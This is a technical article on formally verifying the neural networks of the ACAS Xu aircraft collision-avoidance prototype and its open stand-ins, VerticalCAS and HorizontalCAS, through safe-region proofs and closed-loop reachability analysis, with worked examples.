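# Closed-loop reachability analysis of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

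## The networks, the aircraft and the question to be proved

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tracks nearby traffic and commands a manoeuvre when a collision threatens. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsors as the successor to TCAS, the equipment airliners carry today. During its development, engineers compressed an early prototype of its decision table into neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved the first properties of a set of 45 such networks, which have since become a standard test for neural network verification software.

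Most of those proofs concern a single run of a single network. Closed-loop reachability analysis addresses the harder problem of whether two aircraft can come dangerously close when one of them follows the networks' commands second after second, and each turn it makes changes the inputs to the next run. All of this work uses prototype networks, or public stand-ins for them, and simplified models of flight, so none of its results are findings about the certified system.

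Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, after airspace rules and air traffic control, and it acts mostly in the final minute before an impending collision (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the other is the intruder. An advisory is the command that the system issues in each cycle. The event to rule out is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision, but the definition is convenient because it lets analysts treat both aircraft as points.

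### From a decision table to 45 networks

TCAS chooses its advisories by hand-written rules. The designers of ACAS X formulated the choice as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each outcome. In the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, a state describes the relative position and motion of the two aircraft, and the actions are turn advisories. The probabilities account for random accelerations by the intruder and a delay in the pilot's response. The rewards are penalties, large for a collision and smaller for issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction.

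Dynamic programming solves this model backward in time. The designers lay a grid over the states and start with those where no time remains before the potential collision. For each state one time step earlier, they compute the expected value of each advisory from the values of the states that may follow. The value of the best advisory becomes the value of the state, and they repeat the calculation for the step before. The result is a table of expected values, one for each combination of grid state and advisory.

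The full horizontal table for ACAS Xu occupied hundreds of gigabytes. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues worked from a version made 180 times smaller by using fewer grid points where the scores vary smoothly. It still had 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and took up over 2 GB.

Modern computers handle 2 GB easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted a version for older avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, judged that a version under 120 MB would be small enough. Decision trees of up to 100 MB changed the best advisory in more than 6% of the grid states. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters changed it in about 2% and needed 2.4 MB. Training put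 a heavier penalty on errors that could rank a worse advisory above the best one.

The large network, however, took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders in the one second between advisories. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore divided the training data by previous advisory, which has five values, and by time to loss of vertical separation, which has nine values on the grid. They trained a small network on each of the 45 parts, so only one small network has to run for any given state.

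Their paper describes layers of 45 units. The public networks that Katz and colleagues analysed are slightly wider, with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and the whole set has just under 600,000, about as many as the single network.

The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function of its inputs, but 300 units could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a tool that verifies one property quickly may run for days on another.

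The networks did about as well as the table in simulated encounters. But simulation only samples the possible encounters, so it may miss a dangerous one. The table that the networks imitate also has no guarantee of safety. If the networks steer the ownship into an NMAC, the fault may lie in the table or in the compression, and we cannot tell which from the NMAC alone.

### What the standard uses instead

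The certified design kept a lookup table. RTCA, the US organisation that develops avionics standards, published the 1,935-page *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), also known as DO-386. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the joint standard as ED-275. The algorithm volume, *ED-275 Vol. II Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020), covers one module that tracks other aircraft and another that resolves threats.

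According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the ACAS X logic interpolates between table entries and accounts for sensor error by averaging the scores over a weighted set of possible states. It also adds penalties during flight, for instance to block a manoeuvre that conflicts with the intruder's own. ACAS Xu can command vertical manoeuvres as well as turns, whereas the prototype networks command only turns and, in the verification studies, receive one exact state. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues point out this difference in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. A collision in a model of the prototype is therefore not evidence of a fault in the standard, and a safety proof for the prototype does not apply to the standard.

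ACAS Xa, the variant for large crewed aircraft, is the furthest along in regulation. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added it to international rules, and a 2025 regulation allowed aircraft equipped with it into European airspace. FlightGlobal called the regulation Europe's first major change in collision avoidance rules since 2015. For unmanned aircraft, new FAA equipment standards took effect on 26 February 2026. They include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace.

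ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters and other rotorcraft, was still a draft when EUROCAE invited comments on it in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*). The need for it had become more pressing after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. The ALERT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the FAA to work towards a finished ACAS Xr standard and would require ACAS Xa on some aircraft (House Armed Services Committee, *ALERT Act Section by Section*). In November 2026 House and Senate lawmakers agreed on safety reforms that followed the same accident, though *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that they were still negotiating the military provisions.

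### One advisory cycle

The prototype describes an encounter by seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range or values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | Direction to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
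| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ (tau) | Time to loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 s |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | COC, WL, WR, SL, SR |

Angles increase counter-clockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the ownship's left. The maximum distance is ten nautical miles. Tau, the only vertical information in the list, is the number of seconds until the aircraft are at about the same altitude, and zero means they already are.

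Of the five advisories, clear of conflict (COC) requires no turn. Weak left and weak right (WL, WR) command a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right (SL, SR) command 3 degrees per second.

Each network receives only the distance, the two angles and the two speeds. Tau and the previous advisory determine which network runs. For example, if the last advisory was weak left and tau is 5, the system uses the network trained for that pair. When both aircraft fly level at the same altitude, tau stays at zero, so only five of the 45 networks run. Many closed-loop studies cover only this case.

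Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out the closed loop with a cycle of one second:

1. The system measures the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft.
2. It converts them into ρ, θ and ψ and scales the five network inputs as in training.
3. It selects the network for the current tau and the previous advisory.
4. The network computes five scores, one for each advisory.
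5. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.
6. The ownship turns at the commanded rate for one second while the intruder flies on. The new advisory then becomes the previous one, and the cycle repeats.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use the same loop but with a two-second cycle, so their results and those of Bak and Tran describe slightly different systems.

The conversion in step 2 turns map coordinates into polar ones. Write (x_own, y_own) and (x_int, y_int) for the two positions, and φ_own and φ_int for the headings, measured counter-clockwise from the x axis. Then

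ρ = √[(x_int − x_own)² + (y_int − y_own)²]

θ = atan2(y_int − y_own, x_int − x_own) − φ_own

ψ = φ_int − φ_own

where atan2 gives the direction of the line from ownship to intruder. The system adds or subtracts a full turn where necessary to keep both angles between −π and π.

For the motion in step 6, both groups use the Dubins model. An aircraft is a point that moves at constant speed v in the direction φ of its nose, and the only thing it can control is its turn rate u:

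dx/dt = v cos φ,  dy/dt = v sin φ,  dφ/dt = u

For the ownship, u is 0, ±1.5 or ±3 degrees per second, with left turns positive. In Bak and Tran's version the intruder flies straight, so its u is zero. With u constant and in radians per second, the aircraft follows a circular arc of radius v/|u|, and after t seconds its position is

x = x₀ + (v/u)[sin(φ₀ + ut) − sin φ₀]

y = y₀ − (v/u)[cos(φ₀ + ut) − cos φ₀]

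Bak and Tran also assume perfect sensors and an ownship that obeys each advisory immediately. A real system would have to handle manoeuvring intruders, noise and delay. They leave these out because, they argue, a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions.

### One second with numbers

In one example encounter, the ownship starts at the origin and flies east along the x axis at 600 ft/s. The intruder starts at (12,000, 12,000) ft and flies south at the same speed and altitude. If neither turns, they collide at (12,000, 0) ft after 20 seconds.

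The conversion gives ρ = 16,971 ft, θ = 0.785 rad (45 degrees to the left) and ψ = −1.571 rad. The system runs the network for COC and tau 0 because the previous advisory is COC and tau is zero. Suppose that strong left has the lowest score.

At a turn rate of 3 degrees per second (0.0524 rad/s), the radius of the turn is 11,459 ft. One second later the ownship is at (599.7, 15.7) with a heading of 3 degrees, and the intruder is at (12,000, 11,400). The new inputs are ρ = 16,111 ft, θ = 0.732 rad and ψ = −1.623 rad. The next run uses a different network, the one for SL and tau 0.

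Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen give a formula for how close two aircraft will come if both fly straight from a given moment on. It yields zero before the turn and 433 ft after one second of turning, which is still an NMAC. A second cycle of strong left would raise the distance to 843 ft. The outcome therefore depends on whether the next network continues the turn, which can't be determined from the first run's scores.

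### Why a property of one run is not enough

An open-loop property is a statement about the output of one run of one network for a given range of inputs. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties. One, which resembles a safety guarantee, is that COC never has the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They proved this property for all 42 networks they tested it on.

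The property applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 rad of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading. The ownship must also be flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. The gap then closes at about 1,940 ft/s at least, so the aircraft meet in under a second. In that time the strongest available turn moves the ownship about 22 ft sideways. The property is true, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn it guarantees comes too late and an NMAC is certain whichever advisory the network produces.

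Extending the property to longer distances would not be enough either. A controller could turn in every cycle while an approaching intruder is straight ahead and still fly almost straight at it, if the turns repeat in the order strong left, strong right, strong right, strong left. At 600 ft/s, the ownship would drift about 31 ft to the left over two seconds and return to its original line over the next two.

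Ruling out such cases requires closed-loop verification, a proof about the networks and the aircraft motion together over many cycles. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their technique with an earlier analysis of ACAS X tables to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of encounters at once, whereas a simulation follows only one. Let X₀ be the set of starting states, and let X₁ contain every state that one cycle can produce from a state in X₀. Applying the same step to X₁ gives X₂, and so on. The union of these sets is the reachable set. If it contains no NMAC, no encounter that begins in X₀ ends in one.

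Computing these sets exactly is difficult because their shapes soon become complicated. If an ownship flies straight at 600 ft/s for ten seconds, with a heading known only to within 10 degrees of east, its possible final positions form an arc 6,000 ft from the start. The smallest axis-aligned rectangle around that arc is much easier to store, but it includes points the aircraft cannot reach, one of them 91 ft short of the arc.

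The rectangle is an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and perhaps other points. If it contains no NMAC, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the NMAC may be spurious, arising only from the extra points. Over-approximation is the usual way to make a method sound, which means that the method never classifies an unsafe system as safe within the model it analyses. However, it can produce false alarms, which become more likely with every cycle because the excess in each set carries over to the next.

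The networks also complicate the analysis because a set of states may straddle the boundary between two advisories, so that the aircraft turns left from some states and right from others. The analysis must then split the set or follow both branches, and each branch uses its own network in the next cycle. With five advisories, 20 cycles allow about 95 trillion command sequences, and the analysis has to establish that most of them never occur.

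Forward analysis starts from the initial states and searches for an NMAC, while backward analysis, or backreachability, starts from the NMAC states and finds the earlier states that could have led to them. For a given advisory the Dubins motion is easy to reverse, so one backward step moves the aircraft back by a second and keeps only the states in which a network would have issued that advisory. If the search reaches a valid initial state, it has found a candidate collision, and if no predecessors remain anywhere, there is no path to an NMAC. Backward analysis is attractive because it starts from a small region. A circle of radius 500 ft has less than a ten-thousandth of the area of the networks' full operating range.

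Any such analysis must also choose when to check for an NMAC. Bak and Tran check once a second, when the system issues an advisory, which can miss an NMAC between fast aircraft. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 1,500 ft apart and approach head-on at 1,200 ft/s each. One second later they have passed each other and are 900 ft apart. Their separation exceeds 500 ft at both checks, although they were closer than that for about 0.4 seconds in between.

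An NMAC at one of the checked moments is also an NMAC in continuous time, so a counterexample found this way is valid. A proof that covers only whole seconds, however, does not rule out an NMAC between them. An analyst can cover the time between checks by enlarging each set to include all the motion up to the next check, but this makes spurious collisions more likely again.

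## Safe regions: turning the encounter into a test on one network run

The earliest route to a closed-loop guarantee uses safe regions instead of computing reachable sets. From the equations of motion, the analyst derives the region of states in which the ownship can still avoid a collision after a given advisory. The analyst then checks that the system never issues the advisory outside that region. For a neural network, this is an open-loop property, so a tool such as Reluplex can check it, yet the result holds for the whole encounter.

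### Regions proved safe for ACAS X

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues introduced the approach in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and extended it in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). They studied the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft, which issues only vertical advisories. Its lookup table defined 29 million interpolation regions in five dimensions, too many to verify directly, so they first proved which advisories are safe in which states, independently of the table.

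Their model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the simplest version, the aircraft fly head-on at a constant closing speed, the intruder's vertical speed stays constant, and the pilot responds at once. Each advisory sets a target vertical speed and a minimum acceleration towards it. Under CL1500, for example, the pilot must climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate.

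A pilot may also climb harder than this, so infinitely many flight paths comply with the advisory. All of them lie on or above the path of minimum compliance, which Jeannin and colleagues call the nominal trajectory. The NMAC zone is a flat cylinder around the ownship that moves with it along this trajectory. If the intruder is always below or to the side of the cylinder, no compliant path leads to an NMAC. The intruder positions where this holds form the advisory's safe region. Positions above the path are excluded because the pilot may climb into them.

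Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that the model never reaches an NMAC if two conditions hold. The encounter must start in the safe region of its current advisory, and the system may issue a new advisory only when the encounter is in the new advisory's safe region.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. The invariant here is that the encounter lies in the safe region of the current advisory, which contains no NMAC states. It stays true while the ownship follows the advisory, because the region accounts for the whole remaining flight path. It also stays true when the advisory changes, because the new advisory must be safe in the current state.

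This argument is the same for every cycle, so the analyst need not follow the encounter cycle by cycle or work out which advisory sequences can occur. It also covers every moment between advisories, which a check once a second does not.

The guarantee extends to a network if the network selects a safe advisory in every state that satisfies the invariant. This condition involves only one network run, but it must be checked over a large set of inputs with curved boundaries.

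### Safe and safeable advisories

Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with the tables of run 13, a development version of ACAS X. The tables stored scores for 648 billion states, and the check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They found that in about 15 billion of the 196 billion states where the previous advisory was COC, the table's advisory was outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe.

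In one of these cases, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and close at 200 ft/s. The intruder is 600 ft above the ownship and descends at 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship climbs at 1,980 ft/min. If both hold these rates, the ownship is 560 ft above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. The table issues "do not climb" (DNC). A pilot who levels off with an acceleration of a quarter g rises another 68 ft, which leaves the intruder only 32 ft above the ownship when they pass. The advisory leads to an NMAC unless a later one corrects it. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulation and was already addressing it in a later revision.

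Many of the other cases were less worrying because the system often begins with a mild advisory, to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it later if necessary. Its designers therefore considered the test too strict. Jeannin and colleagues responded with a weaker condition, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

To test this, they let the ownship follow the advisory for a short time and find the lowest and highest paths it could take. From the end of the lowest path they apply the strongest available advisory in the same direction, and from the end of the highest path they apply the strongest reversal. If either manoeuvre avoids the intruder, the first advisory is safeable. The number of violations fell to between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion states, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The accompanying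 theorem rules out an NMAC as long as every advisory is safeable, but they did not formally prove that a safeable advisory is always available when the next one is due.

The comparison with the tables also tested only grid points, with exact knowledge of both aircraft, and gave no guarantee for the states in between.

### One boundary with numbers

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, applied these regions to the networks of VerticalCAS, a public stand-in for an early ACAS Xa prototype. VerticalCAS has nine advisories and one network for each previous advisory. Each network takes the intruder's relative altitude h, the climb rates of both aircraft and tau (τ). Here, however, τ is the time to loss of horizontal separation, and the system chooses the advisory with the highest score.

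The networks do not receive the closing speed, so their inputs do not determine how long the aircraft will stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally. Julian and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate horizontally again. The altitude difference must then exceed 100 ft at every moment from τ onward.

Write v for the ownship's initial climb rate, v_lo for the target rate and a for the minimum acceleration. When an advisory requires a faster climb, the altitude on the nominal trajectory after t seconds is

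h_n(t) = vt + at²/2, for t up to (v_lo − v)/a

h_n(t) = v_lo t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a), after that

Suppose the ownship descends at 30 ft/s towards an intruder in level flight and receives CL1500. Then v = −30 ft/s, v_lo = 25 ft/s and a = 8.04 ft/s². The ownship stops descending after 3.7 seconds, 56 ft below its starting altitude, and reaches the target climb rate after 6.8 seconds. The boundary of the safe region is 100 ft below the lowest altitude the ownship can have from τ onward.

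| τ | Lowest ownship altitude from τ onward | CL1500 is safe if the intruder is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | −56 ft | −156 ft |
| 5 s | −49 ft | −149 ft |
| 7 s | −13 ft | −113 ft |
| 10 s | +62 ft | −38 ft |
| 12 s | +112 ft | +12 ft |

Altitudes are relative to the ownship's starting point. With 10 seconds left, CL1500 is safe for an intruder at −60 ft but not for one at −20 ft, because the ownship might pass only 82 ft above it. Descending at 1,500 ft/min or more would be safe in the second case, because the ownship would pass at least 230 ft below it.

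CL1500 is still safeable there. Even if the ownship accelerates upward at g/2 for one second, reversing at g/3 to a 1,500 ft/min descent takes it about 220 ft below the intruder.

### What the verifier has to answer

Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, but parts of these boundaries are parabolas. Julian and colleagues replaced each curve with short straight lines, chosen so that the search region could only grow. In the example, the states to search lie above a curve that bends upward. A line connecting two points on the curve would run above it and exclude some unsafe states, so the sound choice is a tangent, which runs below the curve. A tangent at the middle of a one-second segment is at most 1 ft too low. For a two-second segment, the maximum error is 4 ft. Other parts of a boundary require connecting lines instead.

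The boundaries also depend on the ownship's climb rate, which can take any value between −100 and 100 ft/s. Julian and colleagues divided this range into 100 intervals and used the worst rate in each. For rates between −31 and −29 ft/s, the lowest part of the example boundary moves from −156 to −160 ft.

For each advisory, the search region contains the states in which that advisory is not safeable but another one is. This region is cut into thin slices, each bounded by a range of τ, one straight line above and one below. For every slice, Reluplex had to determine whether any input in it gives the unsafeable advisory the highest score. If no such input exists, the network never issues that advisory in the slice.

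The check ran 42,032 queries in 11 hours. It found 3,957 counterexamples (9.4%) and proved the property for the other slices. The induction requires the property to hold for every slice, so VerticalCAS received no closed-loop guarantee. Each counterexample is a state in which the advisory leaves no guaranteed escape under worst-case assumptions. The aircraft may never reach that state, so a counterexample does not establish a collision.

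COC accounted for 2,605 of the counterexamples. Some exposed a clear fault in the network, which issued COC when τ was low, the altitude difference was small, and a collision was imminent. The straight lines were not the main cause of the counterexamples. In a separate set of 143,048 queries for the network used after COC, the number of counterexamples stayed around 16,600 whether the lines enlarged the region or shrank it.

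A more fundamental problem arises when the system must switch between climbing and descending. Only a descent may be safeable when the intruder is slightly above the ownship, and only a climb when it is slightly below. The two regions can meet at a single point, where the network would have to switch advisories exactly. Because a trained network approximates the table, it will nearly always switch a little too early or too late. Julian and colleagues suggested checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave a margin for the switch, but they had not yet shown that this still guarantees safety. In the same year, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) used forward reachability instead.

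### Checking only the critical states

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues classified states instead of advisories. In a safeable state, the controller can choose any action now and still escape later. In a critical state, it can escape only if it begins immediately. In an unsafe state, no action guarantees safety, and in a fail state, the collision has happened or is unavoidable. They used these classes to build a fallback controller for ACAS X that intervenes only at the last safe moment.

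The division also reduces the work of verification, because a network can make a decisive mistake only in a critical state. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested this on a small network they had trained for a simplified two-dimensional game. The aircraft approach each other at constant horizontal speed, and the intruder tries to hit the ownship, which can accelerate slightly harder.

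They divided the states into 23.2 million cubes and found that 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical. A solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of these, and over 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube, so simulations can make such a network look much safer than it is. The network had two hidden layers of 16 units and chose a single acceleration, so these figures are little help in estimating how often the ACAS X prototypes fail.

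### Exact regions and the VerticalCAS counterexamples

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer returned to the nine-advisory networks in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), with a method that keeps the curved boundaries. The method uses differential dynamic logic, the formal language of the KeYmaera X proofs. It derives a condition on the network's inputs and outputs from the first theorem of Jeannin and colleagues. If the network satisfies this condition throughout the invariant, the original safety proof carries over to the network.

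Their tool, N³V, approximates the curves with straight lines and divides the inputs into pieces that an ordinary network verifier can handle. The verifier lists every region where the network appears to violate the condition. In each region the network is a linear function, so a second solver can check the exact curved condition with a reasonable amount of computation and discard false alarms.

They analysed encounters with an intruder in level flight, for τ between 6 and 40 seconds.

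| Previous advisory | Meaning | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | Do not climb | Safe | none | 0.35 h |
| DND | Do not descend | Safe | none | 0.28 h |
| DES1500 | Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| CL1500 | Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
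| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier climb advisory to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. The positive result for DNC depended on the exact check because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for DNC and DND too.

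The induction covers a whole encounter only if every network that may run in it passes, so the two positive results are narrower than they may appear. Teuber and colleagues left out COC, the advisory responsible for most of the violations that Julian and colleagues found. The network used after DNC can also issue CL1500, and the next cycle then runs the CL1500 network, which failed.

The negative results also need careful interpretation, because the theorem behind the test requires each advisory to be safe even if the ownship follows it forever. A later advisory might correct some of the violations. The ACAS X designers had raised the same objection to the first comparison.

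The advantage over stepping through cycles was large on another problem, in which a car must not hit the car in front. N³V took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time over the whole range of states. Only one of four closed-loop tools could prove anything, and it took 711 seconds to cover 0.1 seconds of driving for 0.009% of those states. But the comparison assumes that an invariant is already known, and finding one is often the hardest part.

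Previously known invariants for aircraft assumed that the intruder never manoeuvres. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed this restriction by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proved that the ownship always has a manoeuvre that avoids the collision if it starts in a suitable region and the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit. Some limit is necessary because an aircraft cannot be guaranteed to escape a more agile one.

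*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the first ACAS X theorem to show how to reuse a proof after rewriting a model. It transfers the result from a safe region defined by all future positions to the explicit formulas that a computer can check quickly. This simplifies the proof about the model but adds no new result about a network.

### Why the method has mostly served vertical manoeuvres

If the advisories are vertical and both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, the horizontal motion only determines when they are close enough horizontally for an NMAC. Jeannin and colleagues showed that any such encounter reduces to a head-on one with a narrower NMAC zone. For example, if the aircraft would pass 300 ft apart horizontally, the radius of the zone shrinks from 500 to 400 ft. The vertical motion then involves only one altitude and one speed, and constant acceleration gives quadratic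 formulas that provers and solvers can handle.

Vertical flight paths can also be ordered by altitude. Every aircraft that complies with a climb advisory ends up on or above the nominal trajectory, so that trajectory alone determines the boundary. Turns can't be ordered this way, because a tighter turn may take the ownship away from one intruder and towards another, and it also changes the closing speed and the time until the aircraft meet. The positions also involve sines and cosines of the heading, which don't fit the polynomial conditions that N³V checks.

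It is also unnatural to ask whether a turn is safe if the ownship follows it forever, because at 3 degrees per second it would complete a circle every two minutes. A useful horizontal region would need to specify when the turn ends and what the aircraft does next. This is possible in principle, and Kouskoulas and colleagues state that their framework can handle Dubins paths, but the resulting regions are harder to derive and to check against a network.

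## 2019: Proofs over a grid of cells

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer found the safe states by computer instead of deriving them by hand. They divided the possible encounters into small boxes, called cells, and computed which cells an encounter could enter from one second to the next. If no chain of cells leads to an NMAC, the networks are safe within the model. The method produced proofs for networks that command climbs and descents and for networks that command turns, although the proof for turns needed much tighter assumptions.

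### The two stand-in systems

Because some of the ACAS X systems were still in development and not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems that resemble early versions. VerticalCAS, the nine-advisory system from the safe-region studies, stands in for ACAS Xa. HorizontalCAS stands in for ACAS Xu and has the same five turn advisories. For each system, they solved a Markov decision process to get a table of scores and then trained networks to reproduce the table. Others have since reused both systems. DLR's software package *pycasx*, for example, runs them in the flight simulator FlightGear.

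HorizontalCAS is considerably simpler than the ACAS Xu prototype.

| | ACAS Xu prototype | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45 | 40 |
| Hidden layers | 6 layers of 50 units | 5 layers of 25 units |
| Network inputs | Distance, two angles, two speeds | Intruder's x and y position, relative heading |
| Maximum distance | 60,760 ft | 50,000 ft |
| Ownship speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 200 ft/s |
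| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 185 ft/s |
| Largest tau | 100 s | 80 s |

Each HorizontalCAS network has about 2,800 weights and biases, roughly a fifth as many as a prototype network. The fixed speeds simplify the analysis even more, because they leave three continuous quantities to divide into cells instead of five.

Julian and Kochenderfer also changed the inputs from polar to Cartesian coordinates for the sake of the proof. In polar coordinates, moving a set of encounters forward by one second would require converting them to x and y, updating them and converting them back, and each conversion would loosen the bounds. The HorizontalCAS networks were therefore trained on x = ρ cos θ, the intruder's distance ahead of the ownship, and y = ρ sin θ, its distance to the left. A cell is then a box in x, y and ψ.

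For VerticalCAS, they considered only intruders in level flight and removed the intruder's climb rate from the inputs. Tau here is the time to loss of horizontal separation. The nine networks take up 103 KB and replace a 1.22 GB table. They choose the same advisory as the table in 94.9% of its states. The HorizontalCAS networks agree with their table in 97.9% of its states.

### From one cell to the next

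The analysis takes five steps:

1. Divide the states into cells. For each cell and each network, list every advisory that the network can issue anywhere in the cell.
2. Mark all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each advisory on its list, bound the states that the aircraft can be in one second later.
4. Mark every cell that these bounds touch. These cells form the next set, together with any in which a new intruder could appear.
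5. Stop if the new set contains an NMAC or is the same as the one before. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The analysis keeps track of tau and the previous advisory for each marked cell because they determine which network runs next.

Step 1 uses ReluVal, an open-source tool that bounds a network's outputs over a box of inputs. ReluVal carries the bounds through the layers as formulas in the inputs and splits the box into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose to be conclusive. The analyst leaves strong left off a cell's list if ReluVal proves that the network doesn't give it the highest score for any state in the cell.

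This step runs the verifier on one network at a time and does not model the aircraft's motion. An analyst can therefore change the assumptions about the pilot or the intruder and repeat steps 2 to 5 without analysing the networks again. The method also works with other verifiers and other kinds of network.

A simpler way to make the lists is to run the network on many states in each cell. Julian and Kochenderfer tried this in a companion preprint, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019). They used the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. With 100 random samples in each of 341,523 cells, they missed one action in one cell. Even one omission invalidates a proof, since the missing action might lead to failure. ReluVal found every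 action in 73 seconds, less than half the time the sampling took. Reluplex took almost 16 hours and reported three extra actions that occurred just outside the cells' boundaries.

The marked cells over-approximate the reachable set for three reasons. If a network issues COC in one half of a cell and strong left in the other, the analysis assumes either advisory can follow from any state in the cell. The motion bounds in step 3 may include states the aircraft cannot reach. In step 4, the analysis marks a whole cell even if the bounds touch only a corner of it.

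### A vertical cell worked through

Write h for the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, v for the ownship's climb rate and a for its acceleration. After one second with a level intruder, the new values are

h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

For a cell with h between h_min and h_max, and v and a bounded in the same way, Julian and Kochenderfer compute three pairs of bounds:

h_min − v_max − a_max/2 ≤ h′ ≤ h_max − v_min − a_min/2

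v_min + a_min ≤ v′ ≤ v_max + a_max

2h_min − v_max ≤ 2h′ + v′ ≤ 2h_max − v_min

The third pair follows from adding 2h′ and v′, which cancels the acceleration.

In an example cell, the intruder is 200 to 210 ft below the ownship, and the ownship climbs at 6 to 8 ft/s. The advisory is CL1500, which calls for a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), and the pilot may accelerate at any rate from 10.2 to 14.2 ft/s².

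| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| h′ | −210 − 8 − 7.1 = −225.1 ft | −200 − 6 − 5.1 = −211.1 ft |
| v′ | 6 + 10.2 = 16.2 ft/s | 8 + 14.2 = 22.2 ft/s |
| 2h′ + v′ | −420 − 8 = −428 | −400 − 6 = −406 |

The first two rows describe a rectangle. One of its corners represents an ownship that gains the least height in one second yet ends that second with the fastest climb, which is impossible because harder acceleration increases both. The third row cuts off this corner and the opposite one, removing about a fifth of the rectangle.

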